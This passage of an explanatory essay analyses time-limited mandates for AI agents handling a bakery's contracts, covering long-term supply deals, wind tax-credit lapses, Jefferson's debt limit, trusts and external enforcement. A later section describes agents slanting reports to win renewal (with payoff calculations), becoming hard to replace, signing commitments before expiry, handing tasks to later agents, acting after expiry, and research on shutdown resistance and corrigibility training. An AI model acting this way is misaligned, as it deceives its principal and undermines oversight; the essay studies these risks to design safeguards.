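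Joan and the mill can get much of the benefit without waiting for a register. Wee notes that the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a United Nations text that countries can adopt, gives priority to any procedure the parties have agreed on for attributing automated actions. Their supply agreement could provide that a contract from the agent binds Joan only if the mill's system confirmed her mandate at signing. The check would have failed for the contract that came back at 11 a.m. on Friday, and the mill would have known to call the bakery.

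## What expiry costs long-term commitments

Checking an agent's mandate at signing protects the mill from an agent whose mandate has already ended. It does less for a mill considering a ten-year deal, because Joan may have to renew her agent's mandate many times before the deal ends.

Suppose the agent asks for a rye flour that no other customer wants. The mill would have to spend $20,000 on a machine with no other use. Joan expects to want the flour for ten years and would pay up to $2,300 a year above the mill's running costs, so she raises the agent's $5,000 limit for this one contract. If the order were certain to last all ten years, the mill could recover the $20,000 by charging $2,000 a year above its running costs, ignoring interest, and the two sides would have $3,000 of gains to share.

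### How giving up a choice can help

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. One of his examples is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, since its promise to repay would be worth little. Similarly, Joan can get her rye flour because the mill could sue her if she stopped buying it.

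Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government that picks the best policy afresh each year can do worse than one that must follow a rule, because people act on what they expect it to choose later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan today may no longer look best when the time comes to carry it out.

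Once the mill owns the machine, it would rather earn $500 a year from it than leave it idle. Joan sincerely meant to pay $2,000, but she could now offer $500 and the mill would probably accept. The mill can foresee this, so without a binding contract it never buys the machine, and Joan doesn't get the flour.

A renewal date gives Joan a new choice. This protects her when her plans have changed, but it puts the mill at risk because she could use the choice to bargain harder. More careful renewals wouldn't remove this risk, since a careful owner is more likely to notice the opportunity.

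### A ten-year promise on a yearly mandate

Suppose the rye contract lasts only as long as the agent's mandate, and each yearly renewal has a 95% chance of going through. A renewal fails when Joan misses the notice or loses confidence in the agent, even though she still wants the flour. The contract needs nine renewals to reach year ten, so its chance of lasting that long is 0.95⁹, or about 63%.

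The mill can add up the chances for each year to find how long the order will last on average:

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹ ≈ 8.03 years

To recover $20,000 in that time, the mill needs about $2,490 a year, a quarter more than under a firm contract. Joan will pay at most $2,300, so the mill refuses and the $3,000 gain is lost. A small mill might want more than $2,490, because it would lose about $17,500 if the first renewal failed. If the mill thought each renewal had only an 80% chance of being granted, it would need about $4,480 a year.

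Frequent renewals make this worse when each one could be missed by accident. With the 63-day term worked out earlier for Joan, a ten-year promise would need 57 renewals. If she had a 1% chance of missing each one, and any lapse ended the contract, the promise would have a 56% chance of lasting the full ten years, compared with 91% under yearly renewal. When long contracts depend on a mandate, the term-length formula should include the loss of those contracts in the cost of a lapse.

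Some commitments depend on goodwill rather than a contract. Expiry does little damage to them when renewal is likely, but a final end date can do a lot. Suppose the mill makes $1,000 a year by dealing fairly with Joan's agent. It could make $1,800 in one year by passing off poor flour, but the agent would never order again. If Joan renews the agent's mandate each year with probability p, fair dealing earns the mill an average total of 1,000/(1 − p) dollars. That is $20,000 at 95%, and cheating is more profitable only if p falls below about 44%. But if the mill knows that the mandate will end for good in December, it has no later orders to lose by cheating.

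### Wind farms and the tax credit that kept expiring

According to *Providing Certainty* (2026), a growing body of research finds that greater certainty about tax, trade and environmental policies encourages investment. The US production tax credit for wind power is a useful case because Congress kept letting it expire. Congress created the credit in 1992 to reward wind farms for each unit of electricity they generate in their first ten years. Until 2013, a farm had to start operating before the expiry date to qualify.

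The table's dates for the early lapses come from Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose (2007), *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market*. The capacity figures up to 2002 come from Bird, Parsons and colleagues (2003), *Factors Driving Wind Power Development in the United States*. The 1999 and 2000 figures are the differences between that paper's consecutive year-end totals. In the last row, the 2012 figure comes from Chen (2024), *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, and the 2013 figure comes from IEEE Spectrum's *US Wind Power Growth Stalled in 2013*.

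| Lapse | Length | New capacity before the fall | New capacity after it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 1999 | 6 months | 884 MW in 1999 | 66 MW in 2000 | 93% |
| January to March 2002 | 2 months | About 1,700 MW in 2001 | About 410 MW in 2002 | 76% |
| January 2013 | 2 days | About 13,400 MW in 2012 | 1,087 MW in 2013 | 92% |

Wiser and colleagues also record a pronounced lull in 2004, when the credit lapsed for nine months.

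The falls in the table exaggerate the effect of expiry, because a project that a developer hurried to finish in 2012 raises that year's total and lowers the next one. A two-day lapse can't by itself have stopped a year of building. Developers had rushed to finish before the deadline, and ten times as many projects opened in December 2012 as in an average month since 2001. Few new ones could be ready soon after Congress renewed the credit, since Brown (2012), in *U.S. Renewable Electricity*, puts the usual lead time for a wind project at 12 to 18 months. EIA's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012) describes the same rush and decline around the earlier deadlines.

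To separate lost projects from rushed ones, Chen modeled developers' decisions. In 2011, developers acted as if the credit had about a 30% chance of renewal. If they had been sure of renewal, they would have started 52.7% fewer projects that year and an average of 24.1% more in each year from 2012 to 2018, for about the same total.

The deadline did harm mainly by leading developers to build too early. Chen estimates that without doubt about renewal, some projects would have been built about three and a half years later, with better turbines. Farms started in 2008–2013 produced 32% of their maximum output in their first year, compared with 41% for those started in 2014–2018. Better timing would have raised total output by 8.7% and been worth $5.9 billion to society. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including that developers were certain of renewal in the later years and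 would have treated any pause as permanent.

Joan's agent could cause a similar rush. If its mandate ends in December, a supplier might press it to sign in November, before the price of flour falls.

Doubt about renewal can also block a deal that both sides would make if they knew the outcome, even if they knew renewal would be refused. Barradale, in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, gives an example in which wind power costs 5 cents a unit to produce and a tax credit is worth 2 cents. With the credit, a developer can sell to a utility at 3 cents. Without it, the two can still agree on 5 cents if the power is worth that much to the utility. But when renewal is uncertain, lenders assume the credit will end, so the developer has to ask for 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3 cents, because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress renewed the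 credit, so both sides wait and the project isn't built.

Joan and the mill could solve this by agreeing on one price for as long as the agent handles the orders and a higher one if a person has to take over. Barradale found that utilities didn't sign contracts with a price for each outcome, partly because they didn't want regulators or Congress to learn what they would do without the credit. Joan and the mill have no such reason to avoid one.

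Congress also let farms that had already qualified keep the credit for their full ten years, even if it expired for new farms. Barradale reports that investors treated this income as certain. A parallel scheme paid cash to publicly owned utilities, but Congress had to fund it every year. Bird and colleagues found that utilities couldn't rely on that money when they financed projects.

Theory also supports this. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* (2020) describes a model by Boomsma and Linnerud in which the risk that a subsidy will end deters investment if existing projects would also lose it, but speeds up investment if they would keep it. An expiry rule should therefore end an agent's power to sign new contracts but leave signed ones in force.

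### Debts that outlast the borrower

Jefferson took up the same problem in his letter of September 1789, where he proposed a nineteen-year limit on public debts and then extended it to laws. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, but at 54 for only one, because any longer debt would fall on people who never agreed to it. In a real population, people are born and die every day, so the limit stays constant, and Jefferson used a mortality table to set it at nineteen years.

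Jefferson wanted France to declare in its constitution that any debt still unpaid after nineteen years was void. He expected this to make lenders more careful and to make it harder for governments to borrow for wars. He imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest due for nineteen years, and argued that the next generation would not have to pay.

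In February 1790, Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that people who enjoy the improvements should meet the debts. A nation might borrow to repel an invasion, for example, and so protect its descendants as well as itself. He thought the United States' own debt was perhaps of this kind, and that nineteen years might be too short to repay it. He believed the dead shouldn't pass on more in debts than in benefits.

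Madison and Jefferson disagree less about Joan's debts than about France's. If Joan borrows to buy an oven and dies, her heirs get the oven, so Madison would expect her estate to repay the loan. Jefferson accepted that a society's laws may require heirs to pay a dead person's debts. He applied his limit only to whole generations, because no higher authority exists to make such a rule between them.

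Madison also objected that a country might have no government for a while if the public failed to renew its constitution in time. A missed renewal can leave Joan's bakery in a similar position, which is why an expired mandate needs wind-down rules. Madison expected each renewal to create new factions as well. This objection is weak in Joan's case because she doesn't need a majority to renew, although people who profit from the agent may still lobby her as the date approaches.

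His objection about property is the most relevant to the mill. If property rights lapsed with the laws behind them, he argued, people would fight over whether to restore or change those rights, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached. The mill's machine would lose value in the same way if the rye contract ended with the mandate. But if the contract outlasted the mandate, the expiry date would affect only contracts the mill hadn't yet signed.

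### Ending the mandate but keeping the contract

Only the agent's power to make new commitments has to expire, which is the main reply to the objection that expiry destroys long-term ones. Suppose the agent, acting within its mandate, takes out a fixed loan of $30,000 for the oven, repayable in 120 equal instalments. Joan is the borrower, so she still owes the debt if she lets the mandate expire after a year. Her bank can make the payments by direct debit, and if she dies her estate owes the balance. The lender has to check the agent's authority only at signing.

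The rye contract can work the same way if it fixes the quantity and the price. The mill then no longer depends on nine renewals and can accept $2,000 a year.

However, the risk moves from the mill to Joan. On the last day of a 63-day mandate, a careless agent could commit her to buying flour for ten years. Her mandate needs to limit how long the agent's contracts may last as well as what they cost. She could let the agent sign contracts of up to twelve months and require her own signature for anything longer. The mill would get its firm contract, and Joan would decide whether to commit for ten years.

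The reply is weaker when a promise needs years of judgment. Suppose the agent also promises to adjust the rye order after each harvest, approve new recipes promptly and share the cost of a bad crop fairly. The mill then relies on the agent's judgment. When the mandate ends, Joan still owes what the contract requires, but a busy owner or an executor who knows nothing about rye may have to make the decisions. A court would find it much harder to tell whether an executor had shared a loss fairly than whether someone had missed an instalment.

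The contract could replace some of this judgment with rules, such as tying the price to a published grain index and sending disputes to an arbitrator. Each rule makes the promise easier to enforce but harder to adapt to an unexpected harvest, and the need to adapt may have been the reason to leave the decisions open. The contract could also name a person to take over the decisions when the agent's mandate ends. But Joan can't guarantee that the same agent will handle the account for ten years. Even without expiry, the vendor's updates would probably change it long before then.

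### Authority that secures a debt

The law has long allowed "authority coupled with an interest" to outlast both the person who gave it and any attempt to withdraw it.

The leading US case is *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823). Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and gave him a power of attorney to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships if he failed to repay. Rousmanier died insolvent, still owing most of the money. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that a power coupled with an interest survives death, but held that Hunt's power had ended because he had a right only to the proceeds of a sale, not an ownership interest in the shares.

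Modern US law gives lenders more protection. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13 of the Restatement (Third), a "power given as security" can protect someone's property or secure a debt. Neither revocation nor the giver's death normally ends it, but repayment of the debt does.

Joan could use such a power to reassure the oven lender, by letting it sell the oven if she stops paying. The lender holds the power for its own benefit and doesn't need her to renew anything. It might use an AI agent to arrange the sale, but the agent would act for the lender, under a mandate that the lender has to renew.

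The exception would be easy to abuse. A vendor could write into its terms of service that the agent's authority is "irrevocable and coupled with an interest", and then argue that Joan's mandate can't expire. Courts have generally refused to treat an agent's interest in earning a fee as enough to make its authority irrevocable, and a vendor's interest in subscription payments is much the same. A renewal scheme should exempt a power only if it covers a specific asset, secures a debt to someone who has given Joan something of value, and ends when she repays the debt.

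### Trusts and the rule against perpetuities

A security power suits a fixed debt but doesn't help with promises that take judgment to keep. Joan could handle those by putting the bakery in a trust and leaving the yearly decisions about the rye order to the trustee.

For centuries, the common law limited such arrangements through the rule against perpetuities. A gift in a trust was valid only if it was certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the trust began. Suppose Joan's will leaves the bakery to her first grandchild to reach 21. All her children will have been born by the time she dies, so any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of their parent's death, with an allowance for pregnancy. If she set the age at 30 and no grandchild had reached it when she died, the gift would fail, because the eventual heir might be a baby when the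 last of her children died and turn 30 more than 21 years later.

The rule against perpetuities limits how far ahead gifts can take effect, which isn't quite the same as limiting how long a trust can last. Like Jefferson's proposed nineteen-year limit on laws, it ties how long past decisions can bind to the lives of people alive at the time, though it can allow a century or more.

Many places have relaxed or abolished the rule against perpetuities. South Dakota abolished it in 1983 and Ireland in 2009, while Delaware abolished it in 1995 for trusts that hold personal property, such as shares. England and Wales set a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts from April 2010, and Florida allows 1,000 years for trusts created since July 2022.

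In *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005), Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach used banks' reports to US federal regulators to compare states before and after they abolished the rule against perpetuities. They estimated that abolishing the rule raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion, or 20%, and that roughly $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished it by 2003.

That isn't good evidence that founders wanted to control their property forever, because a federal tax change in 1986 had made very long trusts a way to pass wealth down several generations without further estate tax. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach also found no visible gain in states that taxed the income of out-of-state trusts, which suggests that tax was a large part of the attraction.

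A legal cap on the length of agents' mandates could come under similar pressure. If one state allowed mandates of unlimited length, vendors might write their contracts under its law, and other states might relax their own caps to keep the business. Longer trusts are also a poor argument for longer mandates, because a trust that lasts 125 years still has a trustee who can respond to events.

### Other ways to reassure the mill

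The mill may still want protection when a contract has to depend on the mandate, perhaps because the agent's judgment is part of what the mill is buying. The table uses the rye machine example again, with the same 5% risk of failure at each renewal. Joan's limit is $2,300.

| Arrangement | What the mill needs each year |
|---|---|
| The contract ends when a yearly mandate ends | $2,490 |
| As above, with one year's notice | $2,380 |
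| As above, with two years' notice | $2,290 |
| Three mandates of three years, each for a third of the order, with one ending each year | $2,160 |
| A yearly mandate, with a bond that covers the unrecovered cost of the machine | $2,000 |
| The contract binds Joan whatever happens to the mandate | $2,000 |

With a notice period, the agent's authority still expires on schedule, but Joan has to keep buying for another year or two. Two years' notice is barely enough to save this deal, and one year is too short. Notice works better when the mill can find other customers in that time, which it can't do for this rye flour. Someone else also has to place the orders once the agent's authority ends, so the contract should set a default quantity.

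Under the staggered arrangement, each third of the order faces three renewals in ten years instead of nine, so it has an 86% chance of reaching year ten. If a notice is missed, the mill loses only a third of its business. To set up the rotation, the first two mandates would need shorter opening terms of one and two years. But each mandate could be out of date for up to three years, and 5% is probably too low an estimate of the risk at each renewal if Joan's plans have had three years to change.

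A long term is safer if the duty is narrow. Joan could give an agent ten years to place one fixed monthly order with one mill, with no power to change the price or quantity. A stale mandate could then do little damage, and the agent wouldn't need to sign other contracts or keep its access to her savings. But if the duty needs no judgment, Joan could use a standing order instead of an agent.

Of the arrangements that still depend on the mandate, a bond protects the mill most. Joan would promise to pay $2,000 for every year left on the contract if it ended early, so the mill would recover its $20,000 either way. If the first renewal failed, she would owe $18,000. The mill would want that money held in a separate account or guaranteed by a bank, since a promise from an insolvent estate would be worth little.

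But a large enough bond can defeat the purpose of renewal. Joan might renew an agent she no longer trusts just to avoid an $18,000 bill. If the bond falls due only when the rye orders stop, she can dismiss the agent and place the orders herself without paying the bond.

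## How agents could evade or influence their own expiry

An agent may push Joan to renew its mandate if its goal extends beyond the mandate's end. Suppose she tells it to build up her savings until she retires. That goal runs for years beyond a 63-day mandate, so the agent can do more towards it if she renews. But if she tells it to pay every bill due before 31 March, another term after that date does nothing for the goal. An agent can have this reason to seek renewal without fearing its end or wanting anything for itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make the same point about a robot sent on an errand.

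This argument has a gap. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which may be to respect what people want. Joan's agent could favour both larger savings and leaving the decision to her. Whether it sought renewal would then depend on how much weight it gave each goal.

### What a slanted report is worth

Suppose renewal is worth 100 to the agent, in whatever units measure its goal. An honest report gives it a 60% chance of renewal, and a slanted one gives it a 90% chance. Joan catches slanting 10% of the time and then imposes a penalty, F. The 90% already accounts for any renewals she refuses because she caught the slanting.

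honest report: 0.6 × 100 = 60

slanted report: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × F = 90 − 0.1F

The agent does better by slanting its report unless the penalty exceeds 300, three times the value of renewal. Joan probably has no penalty that large, because the worst she can usually do is refuse to renew. Suppose instead that refusal is her only penalty, that she refuses every time she catches a slanted report, and that the 90% chance applies only to those she misses. She then has to catch more than a third of slanted reports before the agent does better by being honest.

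An agent whose goal ends with its term gains nothing from renewal, so even a tiny penalty is enough to deter it from trying to influence the renewal decision. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a post by researchers who train agents not to resist shutdown, mentions a similar 2022 proposal by Dalrymple to limit an agent's goal in time so that it prefers to stop after a set period.

Such an agent might neglect what happens after its term ends. In the last week of March, it could run down the flour stock and put off servicing the oven, since neither would affect the bills it has to pay by the 31st. Joan can reduce this problem by making the bakery's condition at the end of the term part of the agent's work.

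### When an agent has reason to wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, wait for her approval or switch itself off. If she approves only actions that are good for her, the robot never does worse by waiting, because she blocks the bad ones.

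A renewal decision has the same structure. Suppose the agent estimates an 80% chance that Joan still wants the mandate, in which case another term is worth $500 to her, and a 20% chance that the mandate is stale, in which case another term would cost her $1,000.

| What happens at the end of the term | Average value to Joan |
|---|---|
| The agent carries on without asking | $200 |
| The agent stops for good | $0 |
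| It waits, and Joan always answers and decides correctly | $400 |
| It waits, and Joan decides correctly but misses half the notices | $200 |
| It waits, and Joan approves everything she sees but misses one notice in ten | $180 |

In the last case, an agent that cared only about Joan's interests would estimate that ignoring the expiry date serves her better. Careless approval therefore lets outdated mandates through and also gives the agent less reason to ask.

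Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can learn something about what a human wants when she switches it off, but not when lightning does. An expiry caused by silence falls in between, because Joan may have ignored the notice on purpose or may be in hospital. The button that Joan could use to end a mandate at once would also give the agent a clear decision to learn from.

The robot's deference also depends on how much it trusts the human's judgment. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Joan's agent might reason the same way about her after a stroke, or about her sister if it judged that the sister knew too little about the business.

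The model also assumes that asking is free. A proper review costs Joan $200, which would cancel the whole gain from waiting in the example. The model covers only a single decision, and it treats the human as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. An agent that reads Joan's email might decide that it already knows what she wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain to learn people's real preferences.

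Private information can undo the result even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Code for the old system does little harm on the wrong computer, while code for the new one crashes it. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, but 1.75 if it runs the safer code without asking and asks only about the riskier code.

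Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows everything it knows. But they find cases in which giving the human only some of the missing information makes the AI defer less. A bank statement would help Joan judge the agent's work, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent more likely to wait for her decision.

### Agents designed to accept an ending

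Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, including by shutting it down. Thorstad lists the four conditions in their original definition. Applied to an end date, they would require Joan's agent to:

- stop when its mandate ends, or help her end it
- avoid deceiving or manipulating her about the renewal
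- tend to repair the safeguard if, for example, the software that checks the date breaks
- keep its helpers and later versions subject to the same control

Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would give an agent no reason either to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed. MIRI, the research institute behind the work, wrote in its announcement, *New paper* (2014), that none of the proposals had been shown to meet all the requirements.

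One approach makes the agent indifferent to expiry by adjusting its goal so that stopping is worth as much as continuing. In the reporting example, expiry would also be worth 100, and the agent would gain nothing by slanting its report. But the adjustment has to be accurate. If the designers set the value of expiry at 90, renewal would still be worth 10 more, and the agent would gain by slanting unless the penalty exceeded 30. If they set it at 110, the agent would do better by losing its mandate and might write itself a bad report. Even with an accurate adjustment, the agent has no reason to protect the end date, so it might not tell Joan that her bank had stopped checking the date.

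Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would prefer 63 days in which it pays every bill to 63 days in which it misses one, but it would have no preference between either of these and a 126-day future, however good the longer one was. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent pursues its goals without regard to how likely it is to last for any given time, so it wouldn't give anything up to last longer.

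For such an agent, the prospect of renewal would count for nothing, so any penalty that made the present term go worse would outweigh the benefit of a slanted report, even a penalty below 300. However, a flattering summary takes no more effort to write than an honest one, so if Joan never penalised slanting, the agent would have no reason to avoid it. If pleasing her earned it higher ratings during the term, it would have a reason to flatter.

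Thornley's theory is about shutdown, but an agent whose authority expires may keep running. To apply the theory to expiry, designers would have to train the agent to treat losing its authority the same way as being shut down.

Thorstad objects that neutrality about length can make agents perform worse. In one example, an agent can press a button to get three more moves in a game and collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many extra coins it could collect. This objection matters less for a mandate, since Joan should decide how long the agent lasts. But a neutral agent would have no reason to spend effort reminding her to renew, even if she wanted it to continue, so the reminders should come from another system.

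### Tests of agents that are neutral about length

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied Thornley's idea by reducing agents' reward when they repeatedly chose futures of the same length. They wanted agents to choose the length at random and then do as well as they could within it. In new grid games, the trained agents collected coins 11% to 18% more effectively for a given length than conventionally trained ones.

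The post about this work, co-written by Thornley, reports newer tests closer to the renewal problem. The researchers trained two small language models on 2,048 multiple-choice questions, then gave them 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could make a longer future more likely only by accepting a lower score for every possible length. An earlier experiment with a smaller model framed the choice as influencing a human overseer.

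| Model and measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average probability of influencing shutdown | 42% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rate of influencing the overseer | 91% | 47% |

Influencing shutdown was Qwen's most likely choice on 59% of the questions before training and on under 1% afterwards. For the larger Llama model, the share fell from 53% to zero.

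The training clearly changed the models' choices, but the smallest model still influenced the overseer in nearly half the cases. The larger Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so had no downside or improved its score for a given length, so it may have learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended. The tests used small models and simple questions, conditions very different from those of an agent that has managed someone's savings for two years.

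One of the researchers also acknowledged, in a comment on the post, that this kind of training doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create subagents. The agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so people might notice them more easily.

### Five failures that don't need bad intent

The table lists several ways an agent could undermine its own expiry. For each, it gives an example of how this could happen through ordinary attempts to do a job well, and an example of what a deliberate version might look like.

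| Failure | Through ordinary optimisation | Deliberately |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing the renewer | The vendor tries several report formats and keeps the one that leads to the most renewals | The agent chooses facts that will make Joan want to renew |
| Becoming costly to replace | The agent keeps supplier details in a form only it can use, because that is quickest | It does so to make switching difficult |
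| Making large commitments just before expiry | Joan asks for lower costs this term, and the agent signs long contracts to get a discount | It signs them so that Joan will need it to manage them |
| Passing work to an agent with a later end date | Scheduling software gives an April task to an agent whose mandate runs until December | The agent passes on the task to keep its plan going |
| Acting after the mandate has ended | The agent pays a bill that is still on its list through a connection that is still open | It knows the mandate has ended and pays anyway |

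Joan's remedy depends on why the reports were flattering. If the cause was the vendor's choice of format, a fixed format with the total spending and all her corrections at the top might solve the problem. An agent that was deliberately trying to win renewal could slant whatever the format left open, so she would also need evidence from other sources.

A mandate can outlive its purpose if agents pass a task between them. Suppose the mill has two agents whose mandates end in June and December, and each hands its unfinished debt collection to the other just before its own end date. If their sponsors keep renewing them for other reasons, the collection work could continue for years without anyone deciding that it should. Ending every helper's authority along with the mandate wouldn't prevent this, because both agents have mandates of their own. The mill should give the task its own end date,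 which stays the same when another agent takes over. (Copies that inherit authority raise a separate problem, which a shared ledger can address.)

Even a well-behaved agent may have good reason to delay when it receives a message to stop, because the message could be fraudulent. *ShutdownMod* (2026) allows an agent four responses to a shutdown request: stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the sender's signature checked. An expiry date in the original mandate gives the agent less reason to delay, because the agent needs to trust only the record and the clock, not a later message.

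### How people extend expiring privileges

People who benefit from an expiring privilege also try to extend it. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that sunset dates in the US tax code encourage repeated lobbying. Companies with a temporary tax break must campaign for each extension, and legislators can use the deadline to attract political contributions. For example, Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it many times before making it permanent in 2015.

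Other legal scholars have defended temporary laws. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that they let legislators learn how a measure works before deciding whether to keep it. In *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009), George Yin argued that temporary laws can encourage restraint, because Congress must face their cost again at each extension. Regular review can also discipline the holder of a privilege, who must show that it is still worth having.

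An AI agent that benefits from renewal has a reason to do good work and a reason to slant its report. If better work would raise its chance of renewal from 60% to 70%, while a slanted report would raise it to 90%, the agent has more reason to slant the report than to improve its work. Joan can change that by basing her decision more on results she can check.

The vendor has an advantage over Joan, much as an organised industry has over an individual taxpayer. Joan decides whether to renew one agent every couple of months, while a vendor with 100,000 customers can learn from all their decisions which reports, reminders and discounts lead to renewal. The vendor has a reason to do this even if the agent's own goal ends with the term.

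### What recent AI evidence adds

Some evidence suggests that AI systems could influence a renewal if they tried. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. But persuading people to donate differs from persuading a principal who has seen the agent's work, and the result doesn't show that an agent would try to win its own renewal.

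Tests of whether models accept being stopped have found resistance in some settings, though Thorstad describes a follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated it.

Models can also exceed their authority for reasons unrelated to renewal. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). An end date is also a limit on authority, so this is a reason not to rely on the model alone to stop when its authority expires. It isn't evidence that the model would seek renewal or resist expiry.

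Researchers could run a more direct test by giving agents mandates with end dates and varying how much renewal would help the agents' goals. They could then compare the agents' reports with independent records of their work. If the reports became more flattering as renewal became more valuable, that would be evidence of the problem in the reporting example.

### Enforcement outside the agent's reach

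If Joan's bank checks the end date and refuses later payments, the agent's willingness to stop matters much less. The bank can make the same check whether the agent is faulty, overconfident or deliberately evading its expiry. A registry can supply the date, provided the agent can't edit the entry.

This protection covers only actions that go through someone who checks. A bank can block a transfer, but it can't stop an agent from emailing a supplier or publishing Joan's accounts. A cryptocurrency wallet may have no such check if the agent holds the key, so Joan would need a wallet that enforced the expiry date itself or required a second key.

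Suppliers and their order-taking AI agents could refuse to deal with an expired agent. Software can easily look up a mandate before every sale. It should check the registry directly instead of asking the buyer's agent whether its mandate is still in force. But a seller that skips the check may win business that others refuse. Under the agreement, a contract binds Joan only if the mill confirmed the agent's mandate at signing, which gives the mill a reason to check.

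A single check that every payment must pass protects better than separate checks by many sellers. Suppose an expired agent approaches 20 mills, and each independently fails to check for expiry 5% of the time. The chance that at least one accepts the order is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If every payment must go through Joan's bank, which also fails to check 5% of the time, a single payment has a 5% chance of getting through. The agent could try again, so the bank should also suspend the agent's access after the first refusal.

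These checks can't detect that a misleading report led Joan to renew. The bank would see a new end date and her genuine approval, and it would be right to accept them.

Evidence from independent parties addresses that problem. In the reporting example, suppose Joan relies mainly on her bank's records and her accountant's opinion, so that a slanted report she doesn't catch gives the agent a 65% chance of renewal, against 60% for an honest one. If she still catches slanting 10% of the time and refuses renewal whenever she does, the slanted report is worth 0.65 × 0.9 × 100, or 58.5, to the agent. The honest report is worth 60, so the agent now does better by reporting honestly, even without any other penalty.

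The evidence has to be independent of whoever gains from renewal. Zhu and Wang judge certifiers by who controls them, because certifiers with different names may answer to the same party. By that test, three evaluators run by Joan's vendor would count as one. An agent can also influence people who give evidence without controlling them. For example, a mill might praise Joan's agent because the agent buys more flour from it than she needs. Joan herself should choose whom to ask and compare their answers with records of what she bought and paid.

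Zhang and Zhang also allow a person's fresh signature to support a tighter limit on the agent's authority, since the agent can't produce that signature. But the signature adds little protection against influence if the agent supplied everything the person read before signing.

Expiry restrains an agent that respects its end date or depends on people and systems that enforce it. An agent that does neither could keep acting after the date, and one that can manipulate its principal may be able to get its authority renewed. Expiry alone is therefore not a remedy for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want from it, but it does make some violations easier to recognise. If a mandate ended on 31 March with no caretaker powers, a payment the agent starts on 1 April is unauthorised even if the bill was genuine, and the bank can establish that without working out why the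 agent paid it.
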